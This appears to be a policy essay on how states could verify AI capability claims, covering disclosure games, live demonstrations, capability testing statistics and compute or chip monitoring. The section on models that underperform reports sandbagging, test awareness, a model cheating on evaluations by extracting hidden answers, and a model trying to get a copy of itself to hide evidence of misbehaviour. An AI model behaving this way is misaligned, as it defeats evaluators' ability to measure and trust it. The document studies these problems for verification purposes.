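These results are about intentions, but some of the reasoning applies to capability claims. A state that has secretly broken a limit on training compute may value its rival's trust more than a compliant state does, because trust protects its secret lead. The rival therefore can't tell the two apart by a gesture that burdens both equally. A state can still bind itself by accepting a penalty for lying, but the penalty applies only if the lie is exposed. Attacking another country exposes a broken promise of restraint, whereas a false statement about a model may never be discovered. If a lie is worth 3 units to a state and has a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the penalty must be at least 30 units to deter it.

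Patell and Guest's most ambitious option is a "foreclosure guarantee", in which the United States would make it difficult or impossible for itself to threaten its rivals, for instance by removing dangerous abilities from its AI systems. This is an upper-bound capability claim about every American system, and costly signals do little to support it. The guarantee would also have to prevent a harmless system from helping to build a dangerous successor, or from contributing to ordinary research that others could turn into a weapon.

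Signals of restraint can also give away information about strength. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more oversight of secret programmes that develop weapons with AI. A foreign government might find this reassuring, or it might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

### When silence gives a state away

A state can prove its strength more easily than its good intentions, because it can demonstrate what it is able to do. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, describes a similar asymmetry between AI agents and the people who deploy them. A more capable agent can imitate a less capable one, but a less capable agent cannot necessarily fake abilities it lacks. Tian credits the idea to a model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris. Much the same is true of states when the rival sets the conditions of the test. Economists use the term "verifiable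 disclosure" for cases where the holder of evidence can withhold it but not forge it.

Sometimes being able to disclose information verifiably is enough to make parties reveal all of it. This result is known as unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981.

Suppose a state's cyber capability is at one of five levels, which its rival considers equally likely. The state can prove its level without effort or risk, and it wants to look as strong as possible. If it says nothing, the rival assumes its level is the average of those at which a state would stay silent.

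| Levels that stay silent | Level the rival assumes | Strongest silent level, which gains by proving itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

A level-5 state would rather prove its strength than have its rival assume it is at level 3. Once the rival expects a level-5 state to do this, it lowers its estimate of any silent state, so a level-4 state would rather prove its strength too. The same reasoning applies to each lower level until only a level-1 state has no reason to speak. Since the rival can work this out in advance, it treats any silent state as level 1 from the start.

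The conclusion depends on the state wanting to look strong. Suppose a treaty bans anything above level 2, so every state wants to look as weak as possible. A level-1 state would gladly prove its weakness, but a level-5 state can produce the same poor results by holding back. The rival therefore learns nothing from weak results and still assumes level 3. Unravelling can support a claim that a state has reached at least a given level, but not a claim that it has gone no higher.

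Unravelling also stops early if disclosure harms the state. Proving a capability may mean revealing where a system runs or how it works. Suppose this does as much harm as looking 1.2 levels weaker. A level-5 state would look 2 levels stronger by disclosing and a level-4 state 1.5 levels stronger, so both still disclose. A level-3 state would look only 1 level stronger, so it stays silent. Its rival then knows only that a silent state is between levels 1 and 3.

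Silence also reveals little if the rival is unsure whether the state has any evidence to show. A government may not have run the tests, or may be unable to show the results without exposing an agent or a source. Suppose half the states at each level have no usable evidence. States at levels 3, 4 and 5 that have evidence will show it, but the rival still assumes a level of about 2.6 when it hears nothing. States at levels 1 and 2 do better by staying silent, because the rival can't distinguish them from stronger states that have nothing to show.

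A strong state may not benefit from proving its strength. In the original bargaining example, a strong A got 0.6 whether or not B knew the truth, because B made the only offer and kept all the savings from avoiding a war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, where the informed party does not want the other to know everything. It finds that, in some equilibria, having evidence to show can leave that party worse off than having none. When a party could offer proof, not offering it can look suspicious.

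### Capabilities that disappear when shown

Most weapons still work after the enemy has seen them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines the exceptions, which it calls clandestine capabilities. During the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. After a spy ring eventually told Moscow, the Soviets did so, and the United States took years to recover some of its tracking ability.

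A software vulnerability is even easier to lose. Once Washington has shown Beijing a flaw in the software of China's power grid, Chinese engineers can repair it, and Washington then loses the capability it demonstrated.

Scholars have mostly argued that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long think this is too simple for a long peacetime competition, where the political gain from revealing a capability may be worth some military loss. They expect a state to be more willing to signal a capability if it could be duplicated and if the adversary might struggle to counter it.

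Two cases from the 1980s illustrate the difference. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. By contrast, the United States kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military command, known from East German intelligence sources. The weaknesses it targeted seemed fairly easy for the Soviets to fix.

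AI may move software vulnerabilities closer to the first case. A government with a single valuable flaw has good reason to keep it secret, but a government whose model can find many more loses less by revealing one. Washington could show Beijing one flaw, let Beijing fix it, and still have others. Beijing would learn that the model was real, but not how many flaws remained or whether its own models could find them first.

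A state can also show what a system does without showing how it works. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) suggests revealing that a missile can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details. He adds that complete secrecy has a military disadvantage, because forces that never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly.

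The United States seems to have made a partial disclosure of this kind with stealth aircraft. According to Green and Long, it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while allegedly feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The case is a problem for anyone who wants to build trust with partial disclosures, because the method succeeded by mixing truth with lies. A Chinese official who knew this history would have reason to be wary of an American demonstration.

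### Disclosure with conditions attached

Evidence of strength may also reveal a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries close to war over territory. Country 2 has either a strong army or a weak one, and it has a weak point at one of two sites. Country 1 would gain by attacking the right site but lose more than that by attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack on a guess. If Country 2 lets in inspectors to prove that its army is strong, they will also discover the weak point, so it may refuse even though it is strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it then makes a low offer and the two go to war.

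Country 2 would have less to fear if it could disclose its strength only to an opponent that had bound itself not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton turn this idea into a general model. Each side submits a "device" that reads the other sides' devices and then determines what its owner discloses and how its owner acts. If every side submits the agreed kind of device, the devices disclose their owners' secrets and carry out the agreed bargain. If one side submits a different kind, the other sides disclose nothing to it and punish it.

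DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable bargain that gives each side at least what it could expect under punishment. To punish an offender, the others share their secrets with each other but not with the offender, and keep its payoff as low as they can. These bargains include every efficient one, meaning every bargain in which no side could do better without another doing worse. The proof does not require a mediator.

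DiGiovanni and Clifton's model also requires that each side can prove its exact situation and that nobody can forge a proof. The sides must start with the same beliefs about how likely each situation is. They also need a shared source of random numbers, and devices that they can read and that actually control their owners' behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have such abilities today, and present the model as an ideal.

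They also show how computer programs could play the part of the devices. If each program's choice depends on the other's, the two could go on checking each other for ever. To prevent this, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 0.01. The mathematics does not solve some harder problems. A government would have to prove that the program it handed over actually controlled its actions, and the program's code might reveal the secrets it was supposed to protect.

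Governments could imitate conditional disclosure by exchanging information in small steps, with each side free to stop if the other does. The United States might describe one class of test results, wait for China to disclose something comparable, and then disclose more. But neither side can take back what it has revealed, and a promise not to exploit a disclosed weakness is reliable only if the side making it is committed to keeping it.

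### Releases, scores and demonstrations

States and companies already disclose a good deal about their AI. Publishing a model's weights gives a foreign government the best evidence, because it can run its own tests instead of trusting someone else's results. Publication also gives the capability away, so a state that controls its companies will presumably allow it only for models it is willing to let its rivals have. The release establishes the country's minimum capability but doesn't show how much better its unpublished models are.

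A model that users can reach only through a company's website is less informative, because outsiders see how it behaves with its safeguards on, and the company may be able to see what they ask. Withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, is even harder to interpret, because the company may have built something dangerous or may just want people to think it has. Giving up sales makes the claim somewhat more believable, though a company might accept the loss if it expects to gain enough in reputation or investment.

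Benchmark scores, which are results on a standard set of tasks, take little effort to publish and are easy to report selectively. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a difficult cyberattack in a practice network. If the developer runs it 20 times, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. The success shows that the model can do the task, but readers who don't know about the other attempts will overestimate how reliably it does so.

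Announcing a test in advance may not solve this problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, but can then run more in private and reveal only the results it likes. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would benefit from choosing which results to reveal, the sender can't get the full benefit of its public commitment. A government with large secret computing resources has this difficulty when it publishes test results, even if it has reported every result honestly.

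A live demonstration can rule out some of this selection. Chinese engineers could build a practice network, keep its design secret until the demonstration, and watch an American AI agent try to break in. Success on the first attempt would be good evidence of a lower bound on the agent's ability, if the engineers could rule out help from human experts. They would still not know how the agent would do against a defended network in a real conflict, how much computing it had used, or how many copies the United States could run at once. The Soviet missile tests of 1957 similarly did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

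The state that stages a demonstration also chooses what will look impressive. Soviet warships in the Cold War carried their missiles and antennae on deck, in plain view. American ships kept theirs inside the hull and looked weaker, although Holmes, drawing on the strategist Edward Luttwak, considers their technology far superior. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal part of a capability to make its rivals waste money on defences against something they only half understand. A government that watches a rival's AI break into a network has to consider whether the rival wants it to defend the wrong systems.

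## Testing a model to find out what it can and cannot do

In a capability evaluation, the verifier chooses the tasks and counts failures as well as successes, unlike in a staged demonstration. A competent verifier can usually confirm this way that a model is at least as capable as claimed, but confirming that it is no more capable than claimed is much harder.

### An evaluation step by step

Suppose a Chinese company wants to publish the weights of a new model, and Beijing assures Washington that the model cannot take over a company's computer network without human help. American testers come to check that claim. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this cooperative verification because the inspected state takes part instead of leaving its rival to rely on satellites and spies.

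The testers first turn the claim into something they can measure. For example, "cannot take over a network" might become "completes a particular practice attack without human help in fewer than one run in a hundred". NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, recommends settling this definition before choosing any test. NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide mainly covers simpler tests than this one, but many of its practices also apply to agents.

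Next the testers choose tasks, which should resemble the real activity and be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones. The tasks should also be new to the model, since a model that has trained on the answers will score too high. The Americans would therefore bring their own tasks and keep them secret until the test began. Even then, their hosts would learn from the tasks which attacks the Americans worry about.

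Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a suitable task called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

The testers then need access to the model. The company may let them send in tasks and receive answers over a network while the weights stay on its own machines. If it plans to publish the weights anyway, it may be willing to hand them over. In either case, the testers need a version without safeguards. For METR (2026), a research non-profit's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning.

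In the next step, elicitation, the testers try different instructions, tools and settings. If they report results on the same tasks they used for this tuning, the score may be too high, because they have fitted their method to those tasks. NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and saving the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. This split is hard to make with large simulations, of which AISI has only two.

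Scoring is easy when a task has a definite answer, such as a password hidden in the target network. Otherwise, testers often use another AI model as the judge and check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. They also read records of the runs to look for cheating and for faults in the test. Finally, they report a bound on what the model can do, with its uncertainty, the tools and computing budget they used, and the date.

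### How little a run of failures proves

Suppose the Chinese model fails all *n* runs. If the runs are independent and its true chance of success in each is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out only values of *p* for which this probability is below 5 per cent. The highest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
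|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that succeeds on about one attempt in four would fail every attempt in one ten-attempt test out of twenty, so ten straight failures do not prove that a model cannot do the task.

In April 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, and it completed the test in three. No earlier model had completed it. If the model's true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester allowed only three attempts would have had about a one in three chance (0.7³) of seeing no success, and might have reported that the model could not do it. Even with ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

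Recording how far a model gets in each run helps testers interpret failures. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps to a takeover, compared with 16 for the next best model. A tester who saw three runs fail about two-thirds of the way through would have good reason to ask for more runs.

An attacker can also make more attempts than a tester. If testers see no success in 100 runs, the true success rate could still be 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 runs without a success. AISI allows each run up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so 299 runs could use almost 30 billion.

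More runs do not help if the test itself is broken. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that two models failed in all ten runs. The agent could not reach a file on the internet that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. The probable cause was a fault in the test environment, but the formula would still put both models' success rates below 26 per cent. Another hundred runs would have tightened that bound without correcting the error. In a second task, the instructions gave a file the wrong name, which caused four failures out of ten.

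Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. They think a more capable model could have worked around most of them. The scores may still have understated what the two models could do.

### One model, several scores

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test or breaking the task's rules. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

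| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Whether to count cheating as failure depends partly on the claim being tested. It should count as failure when the claim is that Sol can do a programmer's job, but it would be odd to mark a model down for breaking into the test when the claim is about hacking.

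METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. That reasoning is sensible, but a Chinese verifier could hardly accept it as support for an American claim about the upper limit of a model's abilities, because some of the evidence came from the company being inspected.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. In the first, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden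 reasoning between requests and to compress long histories.

The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the first harness.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and summarising long conversations raised its score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

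ARC Prize will now publish both kinds of result because they serve different purposes. The plain harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, so it suits a verifier who wants to know which country is ahead. A verifier checking an upper-bound claim needs the highest score anyone can get. Comparing one kind of result with the other can badly mislead, as when press reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the plain harness. TNW admits that it made this comparison. A foreign ministry that relied on these reports would have overestimated how far OpenAI had advanced between the two models.

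The testing method does not always affect results this much. Seah and colleagues changed the instructions given to two openly released models, and separately removed some of their tools, but found no significant effect on success. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million also made almost no difference. But AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A limit that is more than enough for one model may be far too low for another, so testers have to find the point at which each model stops improving. If they run out of money before then, their score applies only to the limit they tested and does not give an upper bound on what the model can do.

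### Why a result expires

A lower bound on a model's capability stays valid for as long as the weights exist, because anyone with the same weights and tools should be able to get the model to repeat an attack it has already completed. An upper bound can fail even if the weights don't change, because someone may write a better harness or give the model more time to run. The owner can also train the model further.

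AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview changed within weeks. After its April test, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the model, meaning a version saved later in training. The new version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three in April. It was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. With so few runs, the rise on The Last Ones could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do. An April certificate stating that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower would soon have been out of date, even though the product's name had not changed.

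Bounds on a whole country's capabilities go out of date even faster, because its companies keep building new models. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time, using up to 2.5 million tokens, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year. For a country to stay below a limit on task length for the next twelve months, its best models would need to test at about a sixth of that limit today. Even that might not be enough, since the newest models in AISI's data had exceeded the trend.

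The task set behind AISI's trend can no longer measure how good recent models are, because its longest task takes a human 12 hours and these models succeed at the long tasks almost every time.

Two governments could deal with expiry by agreeing on an end date for each result and on which changes, such as further training, would require a new test. This works poorly for the Chinese company in the example. After it publishes the weights, anyone can add tools and training, and nobody can recall the model if a later test goes badly, so the original test needs a wide margin for later improvements.

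### Whether the testers have the right model

Testers who reach a model over a network connection see its answers but not the weights that produced them. Even honest companies can mislead testers by accident. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights to save memory or allows the model to read less text at once. It recommends first running a few tasks and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This should catch many accidents, but it would not catch a company whose published scores were too low.

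Testers who receive the weights as a file can compute a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If the company later publishes weights with the same fingerprint, anyone can confirm that the testers had the same weights. A model that stays inside a company's data centre is harder to verify, because the testers also need proof that the machines are running the file they tested, which requires special hardware or a sealed testing arrangement.

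Even when the tested model has been identified, a better one may exist elsewhere. AI companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and they may never release some models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that companies use for their own research, engineering and other sensitive work. California's law SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how a model is used to develop other models. Neither specifies what companies must disclose about internal use, and the industry has no standard way to report it.

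A verifier who tests only publicly available models could miss a more capable one that a company is using internally. Anthropic said it had used Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development. A Chinese verifier who had tested every publicly available American model on The Last Ones in March 2026 would have seen none of them finish, though Anthropic probably already had one that could.

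Charnock and colleagues want companies to report how their internal models are related to their public ones and how well the internal models do on a few benchmarks of AI research and software engineering. Companies would also report how much of their internal computing for running models is used by the internal models. They would report new benchmark scores after every major internal update, or at least every 90 days. The most sensitive details would go only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

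These reports would help a government learn what its own companies have, which it must know before it can make an honest claim to a rival. The rival would see only the public summaries and would have to trust the rest. Such rules would also do little about a model that a military or intelligence agency had trained for itself.

### Models that do less than they can

A model may also deliberately score below its real ability, either because its developer wants a low score or because the model does so on its own. Specialists call this sandbagging. Separately, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use.

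METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of cases in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In these cases, the model put its reasoning into words that people could read. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and measuring this is still an open research problem.

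Neither NAAIMES nor METR gives a rate at which testers detect deliberate underperformance, so it is hard to know how reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose a verifier's tests never raise a false alarm, and the verifier thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deliberately underperforming. If the tests catch nine cases in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they catch two in ten, it falls only to about 8 per cent.

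METR argues that more dangerous tendencies in today's models would probably come to light, because Sol misbehaved so openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it. But it adds that if future models misbehave less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

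A foreign verifier is in a worse position. METR's optimism depends on the developer monitoring its own models and sharing what it finds. A government that wants its AI to look weak has no reason to help, and few governments would give a rival deep access to their leading companies.

A model's low effort can be unintentional. In the joint tests that Seah and colleagues report, one model gave up in about 40 per cent of its failed cyber runs, and the other in fewer than 10 per cent. Nothing suggests that the first model was hiding its ability, but a tester who looked only at the totals could not tell whether it would have done better if it had kept going.

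### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have practised testing AI models together since 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot before their international network first met that November, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Participants tested a single model on two software platforms and compared how differences in method affected the results. Australia took part in another exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders of that exercise.

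The network's third and largest exercise tested agents. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore gave two models simulated tools and tasks such as a request to forge a document or a harmless request with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Two other AI models judged the results, and human reviewers checked their verdicts.

The AI judges were not very reliable. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the reviewers. American and Chinese testers who relied on AI judges in different languages could therefore reach different verdicts on equivalent behaviour.

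Canada's team also found that hidden malicious instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, which made the models look safer in Farsi. The team concluded that the models were just worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. If a government reported the Farsi score as evidence of good safeguards, its claim would soon be out of date.

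The other half of the exercise tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly released models 119 tasks from two benchmarks, with ten runs per task. On the easier benchmark, which had 79 tasks, one model solved 49 per cent of the tasks in some runs but not in others, and the other model did so on 57 per cent. A single run of any of those tasks would have given a result that depended on luck. The uncertainty shrank over the first five runs and then levelled off, so the second five added little on these tasks.

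These exercises show that institutes from several countries can agree on methods and find faults in each other's tests. Cooperation was easier because the institutes were friendly and none had much to gain from a high or low score. China is not a member of the network.

A similar exercise between the United States and China could start with a Chinese model whose weights are already public. Both sides could download it, check that their copies matched, run the same tasks separately and compare results. If the tasks were also public, neither side would reveal anything secret, and any disagreements would have to come from their methods. This would fit the exchange on testing that Bessent said he expected.

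### Which claims testing can settle

Testing settles most lower-bound claims. It can also support an upper-bound claim about one identified model if both sides accept a statement such as "no success in 299 runs, with these tools and this budget, as of this date". The verifier then has to judge how much better the model could do with tools or training that nobody tried. If the inspected state controls access to the model, the verifier also has to trust that the state hasn't deliberately made it perform poorly.

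Testing cannot show that a country has nothing better. Evidence about chips, energy and training has to carry that part of the claim.

Negotiators can make verification easier by choosing rules whose violations a rival can detect. Suppose both governments agree that their companies will not publish the weights of any model able to complete a certain network attack. A single successful test would prove a violation, which is easier than establishing the upper bound on a model's ability needed to prove compliance. Each government could download the other's published models and test them without permission, for as long as it liked and with its best tools. A company that had hidden its model's ability during an official test would therefore still risk exposure after release. By then the model would be publicly available, so the rule would work only if the penalty were large enough to deter the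 release.

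## Inferring capability from chips, energy and training computation

A government that cannot test a rival's secret models can still estimate what the rival had the means to build, because the chips, buildings and power needed for training are harder to hide than model files. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chips are the best input to track, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up very little space.

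The basic sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that. Then 100,000 chips running for 90 days could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The owner may have used the chips for something else, such as running existing models, so the figure is an upper limit on training computation. An upper limit is enough to support a claim that a state has not exceeded a given level, and this one covers secret models as well as declared ones. But it is only as accurate as the chip count, and inferring a limit on capability from it is the weakest step.

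### Counting the chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Inspectors at those factories could record each new chip, and its owners could then notify a central register whenever they sell or move it. Without an agreement to allow this, a rival has to estimate the number of chips from sales figures, export records and spying.

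An inspector can check a large chip register with few inspections. If the owner has secretly moved 10,000 of a million registered chips, an inspector who looks for 299 chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling cannot find chips that were never on the register, and owners bought millions before any register existed. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

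Chips can also reach unintended users after sale. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, gives two examples. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips would end up. A Reuters review of public tenders also found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to rent restricted American chips through cloud services. Even a perfect register would show rented chips sitting legally in another country while a Chinese customer used them.

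Negotiators also have to decide which chips to count. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A register that omits gaming chips would therefore be incomplete, but including them would mean tracking hardware in people's homes.

### Finding the data centres

Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, along with its cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't easily show whether the machines inside are AI chips. This matters less for very large sites, because few other buildings need so much power. Scher and Thiergart think that looking for data centres may work if the only sites that matter are those with more than about 50,000 AI chips.

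Smaller sites are harder to detect from their energy use. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts each, and any of them could hide such a cluster among ordinary computers. They also note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more, enough to power such a cluster. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in two years the same computation would need only 2.3 megawatts.

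Developers already split training between data centres, as Google did for its Gemini models, so a state could train a large model across several small hidden sites. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips each could together do the work of 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical for a determined state, and note that even a 30 per cent increase in cost would not deter one. Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that splitting the training will cause minimal loss of efficiency.

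This is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. Searching still has some value, because hiding from satellites creates other risks of exposure. For example, Baker and colleagues describe how a state putting a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

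### Checking what known chips have done

Even if inspectors can find every chip, they still have to learn what the chips were doing. The most direct method is to repeat part of the training and compare the result with the developer's records. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. This takes far less computing than the original run, but the verifier needs access to the developer's most valuable secrets, or a secure system that can check them without revealing them.

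The verifier then adds up all the confirmed work and compares it with what the chips could have done. Any large remainder is suspicious. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP on paper may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An owner who falsely claimed to have repeated calculations could use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else. That is slightly more than went into DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

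External sensors are a less intrusive check. An inspector could read the code running on the chips while measuring their power draw, then leave and monitor only the power readings for changes in pattern. If the inspector had not first seen the code, the owner could probably disguise training as ordinary use by running it about 20 per cent more slowly, which Scher and Thiergart think a state would accept.

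They prefer limiting the connections between chips. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different data and must constantly share the resulting changes to the weights. Running a finished language model mostly requires sending text in and out. If engineers wired chips into pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods, each pod could serve users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables in person or by camera without seeing any code. But slow links would also hamper models that handle video, and new training methods may need less sharing.

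### How the meaning of a FLOP changes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. It could fall faster, especially if AI systems take over much of the research. The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall at that rate and at two higher rates chosen for illustration. The third column assumes the same 5,000 chips and 40 per cent utilisation as before.

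| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time on 5,000 H100s | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 19 months | Never |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 64 days | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 16 days | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2 days | 1.7 |

A hidden cluster that would be poorly suited to cheating today could therefore be well suited to it in two years, with no new chips. The compute needed after two years differs by a factor of 28 between the slowest and fastest of the three rates, so even a government that had measured a rival's compute perfectly would be very unsure what the rival could build with it.

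The last column uses 10²⁴ FLOP because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training above that level. It would also require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. The ceiling is low, as DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation to train. Even so, if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer within the limit could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in a little over four years.

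Negotiators could lower the limit as methods improve, but each reduction would bring more data centres, universities and small companies under monitoring. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, to slow the progress that makes these reductions necessary. Such a restriction would be much harder to check than a chip count, since a researcher can have a useful idea without unusual equipment. They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can hold back a fixed capability for ever. They would use verification to give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread to others.

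Compute is more useful for judging which state is ahead than for setting a ceiling on a state's AI capability. If every state learns the same efficient methods, the one with the most chips can still train the best models. This inference is weaker than a ceiling, and it fails if one state has discovered a method that it keeps secret.

### Capability without the training run

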